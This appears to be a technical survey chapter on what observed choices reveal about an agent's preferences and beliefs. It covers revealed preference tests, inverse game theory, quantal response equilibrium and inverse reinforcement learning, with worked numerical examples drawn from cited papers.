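The observer may have the right moves and players but lump together outcomes that the agent regards as different. Sen's polite guest takes nothing from a bowl with one apple but takes an apple from a bowl with two. No single ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" fits both choices, which together violate Samuelson's consistency condition. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

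The guest's choices become consistent if, as Binmore proposes, taking the last apple counts as a different outcome from taking an apple when others remain. But an observer who is free to redefine outcomes whenever two choices conflict can make any behaviour consistent. In the extreme case, the observer includes the whole menu in the description of each outcome, so that "an apple from a bowl of one" differs from "an apple from a bowl of two". No outcome then appears on two menus, so no two choices can contradict each other and no behaviour can count against the theory.

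A new description explains something if it also predicts choices other than the ones that prompted it. If the guest is being polite, they should take the only apple when eating alone and leave the last slice of cake when in company. Taking the cake without hesitating would count against the explanation. Similarly, if Ann values "3 dollars each, after trusting Bob", she should cooperate less often when she knows that a coin will choose Bob's move. It also helps to describe outcomes by facts that the observer can check. The number of apples is such a fact, but calling one "the rude apple" assumes what the guest cares about.

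Waiting for an inconsistency before asking such questions is risky, because coarse descriptions of the options can also hide one. In an example from Lehtinen, a man who loathes milk, and always refuses it at home in Germany, visits Bedouin hosts after hearing that it is very rude to drink fewer than two glasses. He drinks two on the first occasion but manages only one on the second. An observer who records the options as "milk" and "no milk" would record him as consistently choosing milk.

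Sometimes a menu changes what the chooser believes. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs. The diner may like good steak best and take the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen can cook steak well. If so, the observer can explain both orders with the same utilities, because only the diner's beliefs about the steak have changed.

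### Options the agent did not have

Observers can also be wrong about which options the agent considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

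The robot in their model assumes logit choice, so it compares each purchase with every option it thinks was available. It therefore treats options the shopper never considered as ones they rejected. Freedman and colleagues tested the effect in small simulated worlds where a person demonstrates a route to a goal past patches of lava. They varied the routes available to the person and the routes the robot thought were available, and measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than if it had known the true options.

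Regret depended heavily on the type of error. If the best route was in both sets, and one set contained the other, errors in the two directions cancelled out exactly, with an average regret of 0.04 when the robot's set was too small and −0.04 when it was too large. Regret was far higher, at 2.06 on average and nearly 25 in the worst case, when the person lacked the best route and had some routes that the robot did not know about. For example, a person with two bad routes chooses the one with slightly less lava. If every other route the robot considers is shorter and has even less lava, the robot infers that the person wants long routes and lava.

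Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should therefore err towards assuming too many options. This advice suits their random sets of routes, but in the peanut example the robot goes wrong by assuming too many. The shopper noticed only one packet, which was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of the shopper's true preferences. Similarly, if Ann overlooked the button for defecting, her cooperation is no evidence of her utilities, but an observer who thinks she saw both buttons will infer that she is generous.

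### Selfish and pessimistic defection

Even an observer who has the right game and options needs to know what the agent believes. In a single round, the inequality-averse Ann from earlier cooperates only if she puts Bob's chance of cooperating above 7/9 (about 78%), so she defects if she thinks it is 70%. A selfish Ann defects whatever she expects of Bob. The observer therefore can't tell from the defection alone whether Ann is selfish or would cooperate if she were more confident that Bob would.

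More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. Under logit choice with a precision of 1, an inequality-averse Ann who puts Bob's chance of cooperating at 4/9 cooperates exactly as often as a selfish Ann who puts it at 1/2. But if they learned that Bob had cooperated, the selfish Ann would cooperate about 12% of the time and the inequality-averse Ann about 73%.

The difficulty is general, because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. Suppose someone would rather win 10 dollars if it rains than if it stays dry. They may think rain is twice as likely as dry weather, or they may think the two are equally likely but find money twice as useful when it rains. Lehtinen quotes the economist Edi Karni's conclusion that choices cannot show whether utilities depend on circumstances in this way.

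One remedy is to ask people what they expect. The economist Charles Manski has long urged researchers to collect expectations as probabilities and use them alongside choices, instead of assuming what people believe. Suppose Ann defects after saying that Bob has a 90% chance of cooperating. If she maximises exactly, the observer can reject the inequality-averse utilities. If she had said 40%, her defection would fit both sets of utilities. Measured beliefs therefore help only when the rival utilities imply different actions given those beliefs.

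The answers may also be inaccurate. People tend to round, and if Ann believes 80% but says 75%, her answer falls on the wrong side of the 7/9 threshold. Someone who has decided to defect may say that Bob will probably defect too, because that makes the decision look better. Paying for accurate forecasts gives people a reason to think carefully, but if Ann is cautious and plans to cooperate, she could understate Bob's chance of cooperating so that she earns something from the forecast if he defects. Being asked may also make her think about Bob when she otherwise would not have. People may not act on the beliefs they report, as the experiment by Alempaki and colleagues suggested.

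### Inferring beliefs and utilities together

Without such reports, the observer has to infer both beliefs and utilities from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that try to do this from sequences of choices. Economists use dynamic discrete choice models mainly to predict how people would respond to new policies, while computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning mainly to train machines from human demonstrations. Both fields describe the chooser by the rewards of each action in each state, beliefs about which state will follow, and a discount factor.

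Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour alone does not determine these three things, even if the observer knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. With ten states and two actions, for example, behaviour provides ten numbers: the probability of choosing the first action in each state. The person's beliefs alone can require 180, because each of the 20 combinations of state and action needs nine probabilities for the next state (the tenth follows because they sum to one).

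The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. In Ann's case, the observer would count how many Bobs cooperate and assume that she knows the figure. This lets researchers estimate beliefs from records of what happened, but it leads them to attribute any error in her beliefs to her utilities. If 90% of Bobs cooperate but Ann, who is inequality-averse, expects only half of them to, the observer will conclude from her defection that she is selfish. Rawat and Rust add that newer "model-free" methods, which learn from recorded sequences of events without estimating probabilities, implicitly rely on the same assumption.

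In some settings it is more reasonable to fix the utilities and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and coauthors on where professional tennis players aim their serves. The researchers assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form the server's beliefs could take. This let them estimate how servers thought each direction would affect their chances of winning, and they attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. The assumption about rewards is plausible for professionals, but a server who was saving energy for a later game would appear to hold a mistaken belief.

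These assumptions are hard to check directly, but researchers can test the predictions they lead to. Rawat and Rust report that Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. That is good evidence that the model suited that treatment. But a model with the wrong combination of beliefs and utilities can also predict well, as long as the treatment does not affect the part it has wrong.

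### Limits when the utilities are known

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, examine how much uncertainty remains when the observer already knows the utilities. They consider an AI system that maximises expected utility using a world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what. They assume that the system is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it, but the observer may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment.

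In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Blood pressure also affects recovery. Two-fifths of the patients naturally have blood pressure at a certain level. All of these patients recover with B, and half recover with A. Across all patients, 60% recover with B and 40% with A, so the AI chooses B. It then moves to a clinic where another drug puts every patient's blood pressure at that level.

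Nobody has seen how the other three-fifths of patients would do at that level. The AI might believe that treatment B would cure two-thirds of them and A none, making B better overall, by 80% to 20%. Or it might believe that A would cure all of them and B none, making A better, by 80% to 40%. Both sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen. An observer who assumed the first set and then saw the AI choose A could conclude that it no longer wanted patients to recover.

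Among the patients who already had that blood pressure, B cures more than A does, and the difference equals one-fifth of the whole population. The other patients make up three-fifths of the population and could shift the comparison by that much in either direction, so the AI might think B is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4. The observer could rule out A only if B's known advantage were larger than the share of patients whose response is unknown. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition and show that watching the AI in more environments can narrow the range. If the AI learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out anything from its past behaviour.

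These are worst-case limits, and an observer who knows something about how the AI thinks blood pressure affects recovery can narrow them. Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong, it might think B is worse by as much as 0.55. The range also widens if the AI pursues its own notion of recovery, which usually but not always agrees with the one the observer measures. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, the AI's behaviour with the original patients places no limit on which treatment it will prefer at the new clinic.

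## What play in a game reveals about payoffs

An observer who assumes that players are in equilibrium is assuming that each correctly expects what the others do, so only the payoffs are left to infer. But one set of payoffs is consistent with any behaviour. If Ann and Bob are each indifferent between all outcomes, neither can gain by switching strategies, so every combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. The observer has to exclude this constant game to learn anything about the payoffs.

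Suppose Ann and Bob both defect, and the observer takes this to be an equilibrium. This implies one inequality for Ann's payoffs: when Bob defects, defecting is worth at least as much to her as cooperating. The inequality holds for the selfish Ann (1 against 0) and the inequality-averse Ann (1 against −2.5), but not for the altruistic Ann with a weight of 0.75 (1.75 against 3.75). If both had cooperated, the observer would have inferred instead that when Bob cooperates, cooperating is worth at least as much to Ann as defecting, which rules out only the selfish Ann of these three.

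The constant game satisfies both inequalities because it makes the two sides of each equal. In *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games*, Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2018) therefore accept an explanation only if the observed play is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any player who switches alone does worse. This rules out the constant game but still allows some games that explain almost as little. For example, Ann's payoff might be 1 whenever she defects and 0 whenever she cooperates, regardless of the money.

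Another approach is to normalise the utilities. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, require each player's utility parameters to sum to 1, which excludes a game of zeros but not one with a payoff of 1/4 in every cell. They suggest avoiding such solutions by choosing the non-negative utilities with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, but that rule seems to pick the constant game whenever the constraints allow it.

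Play reveals more if we assume a form for the utilities. If Ann's utility is her own dollars plus $\alpha$ times Bob's, the constant game is impossible. Mutual defection then implies that $\alpha$ is at most 1/4, and mutual cooperation implies that $\alpha$ is at least 2/3. These limits depend on the assumed form, which leaves out inequality aversion.

### Mixed strategies and the opponent's payoffs

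When players randomise, their behaviour can be informative about someone else's payoffs. Consider an asymmetric version of matching pennies, with Row's payoff first and $x$ greater than zero:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | x, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

One player would want to switch in every cell, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where players choose at random with fixed probabilities. A player is willing to randomise only if both actions are equally good. Let $p$ be the probability that Row plays Up and $q$ the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects $xq$ from Up and $1-q$ from Down, and these are equal when

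$$q = \frac{1}{1+x}$$

Column expects $1-p$ from Left and $p$ from Right, so $p = 1/2$ whatever $x$ is.

If $x$ rises from 1 to 4, Row still plays Up half the time, while Column plays Left 20% of the time instead of 50%. An observer who watched only Row would see no sign that Row's payoffs had changed. One who watched only Column might conclude that Column had come to dislike Left, though Column's payoffs have not changed.

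To learn about Row's payoffs, the observer has to look at Column's choices. If Column plays Left 20% of the time, the observer can infer that $x = 4$, but only because the observer already knows the other payoffs. Without that knowledge, the observer can infer only that Row gains four times as much from choosing correctly against Left as from choosing correctly against Right. The gains could be 4 and 1, or 8 and 2. The observer also cannot tell whether Row likes Column to play Left, because a bonus that Row receives whenever Column plays Left would not affect Row's choice.

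Known changes in the payoffs can help identify them. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) gives a method for computing the set of all games that fit play under several such changes, and the set's diameter, which measures the remaining uncertainty. For example, when Row receives an extra 2 units of utility at (Up, Left), Column's rate of Left falls to 1/7 if the original gains were 4 and 1, but only to 1/6 if they were 8 and 2.

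All of these inferences rely on exact equilibrium. Suppose instead that $x = 4$ and both players follow logit choice with a precision of 1, each correctly expecting the other's behaviour. Row then plays Up about 72% of the time and Column plays Left about 39% of the time. An observer who treated these rates as an exact equilibrium would put $x$ at about 1.6. They would also conclude that Column values winning at (Down, Left) 2.6 times as much as winning at (Up, Right), although Column values them equally.

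### Testing equilibrium across many games

Play in a single game puts few constraints on the payoffs, so economists have asked what play in a family of related games would reveal. Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, considers an observer who knows nothing about the payoffs but sees which outcomes the players select in each version of a game, where the versions differ in the actions available to each player. In Ann and Bob's dilemma, each player can have both actions, only cooperation or only defection, which makes nine versions. Sprumont asks whether the players could have fixed preferences that make the selected outcomes exactly the Nash equilibria of each version.

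Sprumont proved that such preferences exist if and only if the selections meet two conditions, summarised in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games* (Lee, 2011). Persistence under contraction means that players who select an outcome from a game must also select it from any smaller game that still contains it (a further clause deals with ties). Persistence under expansion means that players who select an outcome from two games must also select it from the game that pools the actions of both.

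Suppose Ann and Bob both defect in the full game, but Ann cooperates when Bob can only defect. This violates contraction, so no fixed preferences could make both choices equilibria. The versions in which only one player has a choice are the one-person problems from which Binmore derives payoffs, so the conditions also test whether Ann's choices in those problems carry over to the full game. Her choices do not carry over if she cooperates only as a way of trusting Bob.

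Players who pass may still have very different preferences. If Ann and Bob want only their own dollars, they defect in every version that allows it. They would do the same if each wanted only to finish ahead of the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would then both be worth 0, defecting alone 5, and cooperating alone −5. This game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the players have nothing to gain from cooperation. Even complete data from all nine versions cannot distinguish them from players who want only their own dollars.

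Sprumont also showed that if two players select a single outcome from each version of the game, any behaviour that fits Nash equilibrium also fits efficient joint choice under some other preferences. For instance, Ann and Bob might be choosing jointly and both prefer outcomes with more defection.

Lee shows that an observer can rule out pure conflict between two people, meaning a zero-sum game, when their choices violate a condition called interchangeability. If the players select two outcomes from a game, the condition requires them to also select the outcomes that combine one player's action from the first with the other's action from the second. Players who want to coordinate violate it if they select (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) but neither (Up, Right) nor (Down, Left). Their choices are consistent with Nash equilibrium but not with a zero-sum game.

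These tests need a lot of data. The observer must see every version of the game, and the number of versions rises from nine when each player has two actions to 49 with three and 961 with five. The observer must also see every outcome the players regard as an equilibrium, although they reach only one each time they play. The tests also require every version to have an equilibrium without randomisation. Two people who play matching pennies exactly as the theory predicts would fail the tests, because whichever outcome the observer records for the full game, one of them would choose differently in a version where only that player has a choice.

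Lee reports that Adam Galambos extended the test for Nash equilibrium to incomplete data, though such data can leave little to test. Barman and colleagues studied sets of games that are either nested or disjoint, such as those an experimenter creates by adding one action at a time. If each game has a single observed equilibrium and some preferences fit the data, then a zero-sum game also fits them, so such an experiment cannot show that the players have common interests.

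### Testing sequential play

*Game Theory via Revealed Preferences* (Ray and Zhou, 2000) develops a similar test for games in which players move in turn, by removing branches from the game tree. It gives three conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for the outcomes to fit subgame-perfect equilibrium, assuming no player is ever indifferent.

Weibull's simplified ultimatum game, with its choice between an even split and a 90/10 proposal, has the same tree as their examples. Suppose the observer sees the following:

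| Outcomes the tree allows | Observed outcome |
|---|---|
| All three | Even split |
| Accepted 90/10 or rejected 90/10 | Rejected 90/10 |
| Even split or rejected 90/10 | Even split |
| Even split or accepted 90/10 | Accepted 90/10 |

If one person had made all these choices, their preferences would form a cycle, with an even split preferred to a rejection, a rejection to an acceptance, and an acceptance to an even split. With two people, the choices are consistent, because the responder prefers to reject, and the proposer would like the 90% but offers an even split to avoid ending up with nothing.

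Now suppose the responder accepts in the second row, while the other rows that include an even split stay the same. The proposer takes the 90% when acceptance is certain but offers an even split in the full game. This violates the condition that Ray and Zhou call subgame consistency. The other conditions are that the responder chooses the same way in the full game as when the proposer's move is fixed, and that each player's choices between pairs of outcomes do not form a cycle.

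A violation still has several possible explanations. The proposer may not have known that the responder would accept. Or removing a branch may have changed how the players value the remaining outcomes, as the experiments by Falk and coauthors suggest it can.

### Inverse game theory

Revealed preference tests check whether any payoffs fit the behaviour. Computer scientists call the problem of finding those payoffs inverse game theory. Kuleshov and Schrijvers start from a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommended action, as drivers do from a traffic light, and nobody can gain by ignoring it. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent of each other.

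If the observer knows how often each outcome occurs, the unknown utilities must satisfy a set of inequalities. Each requires that a player who is recommended one action does at least as well on average by taking it as by switching to another. The inequalities are linear in the utilities, so standard methods can solve them quickly. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that this remains true with many players if a few parameters describe the utilities, as when each driver's delay on a road depends only on how many others use it. Since finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even with two players, explaining an equilibrium can be easier than computing one. But if the observer must also work out the game's structure, such as which players affect each other, the problem becomes NP-hard.

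Many utilities usually satisfy the inequalities, which is a problem for an observer who wants a prediction. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory*, choose a point near the centre of the set of solutions. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, predict behaviour without first choosing a payoff function.

One method assumes that each player's utility is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. Ann's features might be her dollars and Bob's, which allows for selfishness, altruism and spite. A player's regret is the most she could have gained on average by a systematic change, such as defecting whenever she had cooperated. Since the true weights are unknown, the method requires the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the weights are. The constant game, in which every outcome has the same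 payoff, causes no trouble here because no behaviour has any regret under it.

Infinitely many predictions usually satisfy this requirement. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, which minimises worst-case error by a standard measure. The method can also predict play in a new game with the same features, if behaviour that has little regret under some weights in the old game also has little in the new one. This depends on having the right features. A model that includes only Ann's dollars and Bob's would get her preferences wrong if she dislikes inequality.

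### How much data the feasible set needs

An observer can also report the whole feasible set, which contains every payoff function compatible with the observed behaviour. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) works out how many rounds of play an observer needs to estimate this set for two players with $n$ actions each. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The error $\epsilon$ is the largest distance from any point in either the true or the estimated set to the other set.

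If the players are in an exact equilibrium, no fixed number of observed rounds is enough to infer their payoffs in every case. Suppose Bob always defects. If Ann always defects too, she may value defecting more than cooperating by any amount. If she instead randomises and cooperates in about one round per million, exact equilibrium requires her to value the two equally. The feasible sets of payoffs are very different, but an observer would probably have to watch about a million rounds to tell the two strategies apart, and longer if she cooperated even more rarely.

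The problem becomes solvable if players use each of their actions either never or with at least some minimum probability $\pi_{\min}$. To achieve an error below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the observer then needs a number of rounds on the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log(1/(1-\pi_{\min}))} + \frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The left-hand term is the number of rounds needed to find out which actions the players use. For example, an observer needs about 300 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing an action that a player takes 1% of the time. The other term is the number of rounds needed to estimate the frequencies, and it quadruples when the target error is halved. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Their own method records how often each player takes each action and returns all the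 payoffs for which those frequencies are an equilibrium.

It is more realistic to let players fall slightly short of their best response, by up to $\alpha$ on average. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with altruism.) If $\alpha = 0.1$ and Ann cooperates a fifth of the time while Bob always defects, defecting can be better for her by at most 0.5. If she cooperates only 1% of the time, her mistakes cost so little on average that the data place no upper limit on her preference for defecting. The number of rounds needed is now on the order of

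$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\alpha}$$

when $\epsilon$ is small. The observer therefore needs more data if the players are closer to exact equilibrium, because small differences in rare actions then matter more.

These formulas describe how fast an observer can find the boundary of the feasible set. More rounds of the same game do not shrink the true set, which always contains the constant game.

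### What noise reveals

Noisy behaviour can be more informative than exact maximisation. If Ann always picks the better of two actions, the observer learns only which one it is, but if she follows logit choice, how often she picks it also shows how much better it is. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) reports that an observer who can choose the leader's moves can efficiently learn the follower's payoffs from noisy responses, even where learning them from perfectly rational responses is intractable.

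*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to zero-sum games. Each player maximises expected payoff plus a bonus for the entropy of their own strategy. The result is a quantal response equilibrium, the combination of logit choice and correct beliefs that McKelvey and Palfrey proposed. The log odds of one action over another then equal the difference in their expected payoffs multiplied by the precision. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, this gives $m+n-2$ linear equations. The observer can recover at most that many unknown parameters, and that many only if the equations are independent.

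In one zero-sum version of matching pennies, Column pays Row $x$ at (Up, Left), $y$ at (Down, Right) and nothing otherwise. The players' choice frequencies give the observer two equations in these two unknowns, which the observer can solve unless $x$ equals $y$. If they are equal, both players choose each action half the time however large the payoffs are, so the observer cannot infer the size of the payoffs from their behaviour.

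When the equations do determine the parameters, the squared error of the estimated payoff matrix after $N$ rounds is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most on the order of

$$\frac{m^2+n^2+(m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

If they do not, Liao and colleagues construct a set that contains the feasible parameters with high probability and approaches the feasible set at a rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$. They extend the approach to games whose state changes over time. The results depend on the strong assumptions that the game is zero-sum, that payoffs are linear in known features, and that the observer knows the precision, which fixes the unit of the payoffs.

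The form of the noise matters even more. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that without strong assumptions about the noise, quantal response equilibrium can explain any behaviour in a single game, as long as players take every action with positive probability.

Suppose that Ann and Bob each cooperate 80% of the time and want only their own dollars. Cooperating earns Ann 2.4 dollars on average and defecting earns her 4.2, so logit choice cannot explain her behaviour. But suppose that her mood varies at random, adding 2 to her utility from cooperating 80% of the time and subtracting 8 otherwise. The mood's effect averages zero, and she cooperates exactly when her mood is good, because cooperating is then worth 4.4 to her and defecting 4.2. If Bob has similar moods, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. Haile and colleagues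 prove that such a construction is always possible, even if the noise must be independent across actions, or must have the same distribution for each.

Any payoffs can explain any such behaviour, so an observer can learn nothing about payoffs from behaviour in a single game without restricting the noise further. Logit choice restricts it, but Haile and colleagues point out that the restriction can be weak in symmetric games with two actions, as it was in Ann and Bob's. A good fit in such games is therefore little evidence for the theory or for the payoffs the researcher assumed.

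Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) responded in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* by restricting behaviour directly. In their version, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and choose an action more often when its expected payoff rises and nothing else changes. Under this rule, the 80% cooperation rate would show that Ann and Bob are not simply maximising their own dollars with noise. The rule can fail for reasonable kinds of noise, such as when some actions are more prone to error than others, though Goeree and coauthors suggest this is rare in practice.

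Haile and colleagues favour comparing behaviour across games, assuming that the noise stays the same. Under this assumption, Ann's moods would never lead her to cooperate when defecting is better by more than 2 dollars, which an experimenter could easily check. They also propose removing some of a player's actions. As long as the opponents' behaviour does not change, this should never make the player less likely to choose any remaining action. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) developed a test that does not require specifying the noise distribution, and applied it to laboratory data.

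The assumption of constant noise may be wrong. Haile and colleagues cite one experiment in which a single noise distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs, and a study in which such a distribution predicted poorly across different games. In an asymmetric matching pennies experiment, researchers rejected quantal response equilibrium with independent, identically distributed noise, but could fit the data after allowing for risk aversion. The observer again has to choose between revising the model of the errors and revising the utilities.

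### Learning the solution concept from data

The observer may also be wrong to assume equilibrium of any kind. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) gives an example in which this mistake leads to bad policy. Two firms decide whether to enter a market. Each has its own cost, which the firms know but the observer does not, and a firm earns an additional $\eta$ if it enters alone. A firm enters whatever its rival does if its cost is below zero, and stays out if its cost is above $\eta$. When both firms' costs are between these values, each wants to enter only if the other does not.

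In a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, exactly one firm enters in these intermediate cases, but cautious firms that prepare for the worst would both stay out. The two theories can predict the same frequencies of markets with zero, one and two firms, as long as $\eta$ is larger for the cautious firms.

For example, suppose costs follow independent standard normal distributions and the firms are cautious, with $\eta = 0.84$. Then 13% of markets have no firm. An observer who assumes Nash equilibrium can fit the data perfectly with $\eta = 0.36$. If a government then offers one of the firms a subsidy of 0.44 for entering a market alone, the observer predicts that the share of markets without a firm will fall to about 8%, but it rises to 14%. This is because the subsidy creates more cases in which either firm could profitably enter alone, and both cautious firms stay out in those cases.

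Kashaev and Salcedo also give conditions under which an observer can tell which theory produced the data. The observer needs a measured characteristic of each firm that affects its own profit, such as an airline's distance from the market. These characteristics must vary without limit and affect behaviour only through the firms' payoffs. The unmeasured part of costs must follow a normal distribution or meet weaker technical conditions.

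Such variation helps because some markets are so unattractive to one firm that it is certain to stay out. The other firm then faces a one-person decision, so the observer can learn about its payoffs without assuming anything about equilibrium. The observer can then use those payoffs to examine markets where both firms might enter, and see whether one firm enters or both stay out.

The method still assumes that firms never choose an action they could rule out by reasoning about each other's payoffs. It also needs data from extreme cases, and real airlines are never infinitely far from a market. With a narrower range of distances, the observer may be unable to tell Nash equilibrium play by firms with a small $\eta$ from cautious play by firms with a large $\eta$.

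## Inverse reinforcement learning and the rewards it cannot tell apart

An observer studying an agent that acts alone does not have to assume an equilibrium. But if the agent's actions affect what it can do later, each choice reflects both the immediate reward and the rewards the agent expects afterwards. The observer sees only the choice, and has to work out how much of its appeal came from the immediate reward.

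### Decisions over time

Computer scientists describe such an agent with a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function gives a number for each step. The discount factor, written $\delta$ in the repeated dilemma, is $\gamma$ here. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Ann's repeated dilemma against an unforgiving Bob fits this description, with one state where he is still cooperating and another where he has stopped.

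A simpler example has two rooms, A and B, with a door between them. In either room the agent can choose "stay" or "move". Staying in B gives a reward of 1, every other action gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. In B the agent does best to stay forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In A it does best to move, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting one step in A before moving is worth only 8.1, as is leaving B and coming straight back.

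Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of recovering a reward function from a policy, the reverse of finding a good policy for a known reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and proposed ways to choose among them.

### Maximum-margin inference

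Ng and Russell first considered rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose the reward is $x$ in A and $y$ in B. The agent then gets the same reward this step whichever button it presses, so only the value of the next state matters, as Oh shows in the university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Moving to B and staying there is therefore optimal exactly when $y \ge x$.

This condition allows $x = y$, which would mean that the agent does not care where it is. To avoid such answers, Ng and Russell preferred the reward that gives the observed actions the widest margin over the alternatives. Here that margin is $0.9(y - x)$ for each observed action, so the method makes $y$ as large and $x$ as small as it can. If the observer restricts rewards to between 0 and 1, A gets 0 and B gets 1. If the observer allows rewards between −1 and 1, A gets −1, and the agent appears to dislike A even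 though its behaviour is the same.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) instead assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the features are staying in B and moving. An agent that starts in A, moves once and then stays has a discounted count of 9 for staying in B and 1 for moving. The observer starts with a guessed policy, such as never leaving A, which has counts of 0 and 0. The observer then finds the weights (with squares summing to at most 1) that favour the observed behaviour over the guesses by the widest margin. Here the weights are 0.99 for staying in B and 0.11 for moving. The observer computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of guesses and repeats until some policy's counts nearly match the agent's. In this example, the first computed policy matches.

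The policy is right, but the agent does not actually get 0.11 for moving. If the first guess had been to move at every step, the weights would have been 0.71 and −0.71, which would also lead to the right policy but would suggest that the agent dislikes moving as much as it likes staying in B. Total reward is weights times counts, so two policies with the same counts earn the same reward whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng therefore promised only that their algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, and said that it might never recover that reward.

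### Maximum-entropy inference

Real agents sometimes leave B, which an exact maximiser would never do. Maximum-causal-entropy inference, which Brian Ziebart developed, assumes that the agent maximises its expected discounted reward plus a bonus at each step for the entropy, or randomness, of its choice. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the agent's behaviour satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

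$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

Here $P$ gives the transition probabilities, $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in $s$, including future bonuses. The last formula is logit choice with a precision of 1. With the original rewards, the agent moves from A 67% of the time and stays in B 84% of the time. (Ordinary logit choice, which ignores the agent's own future randomness when valuing actions, gives 71% and 87%.)

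To infer the reward, the observer again writes it as a sum of features with weights $\theta$ and looks for the weights that make the observed actions most likely. If later steps count for less, in line with the discount factor, the log-likelihood and its gradient are

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - V_\theta(s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \mu_{\text{observed}} - \mu_\theta$$

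where $\mu_{\text{observed}}$ contains the agent's discounted feature counts and $\mu_\theta$ those of an agent with weights $\theta$. The gradient is this simple because the terms for future features cancel from one step to the next.

Suppose the only feature is staying in B, and the agent starts in A. The agent's discounted count of stays in B is about 6.0. With $\theta = 0$, the model's agent would press buttons at random and have a count of 2.25, so the gradient is about 3.8 and the observer raises $\theta$. The counts match at $\theta = 1$, the true weight. The observer finds this weight only because the list of features was right and so short that no other reward built from it fits.

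### The same model in economics

Economists had already derived the same formulas in a different way, using the dynamic discrete choice models that Rawat and Rust compare with inverse reinforcement learning. In 1987 John Rust studied how the manager of a bus fleet decided when to replace engines. The manager had to weigh the cost of a new engine against the cost of running the old one. Rust assumed that each option's payoff also included a random shock, which the manager saw but the economist did not. In his model, the manager picks whichever option is best once the shocks are included.

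If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail, an outsider sees logit choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that with mean-zero shocks of a standard size, this model has the same values and policy as maximum causal entropy with a weight of 1. This is because the shock to an action, averaged over the occasions when the agent chooses it, is $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$. For example, an agent leaves B only when the shock to leaving is unusually large, 1.86 on average. Averaged over all the agent's choices, the shocks to the actions it chooses equal the entropy bonus.

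No record of states and actions can distinguish between the two accounts, although they describe different agents. In Rust's account, an agent that leaves B does what is best for it at that moment, whereas in the other it randomises, which many researchers interpret as a sign of limited rationality.

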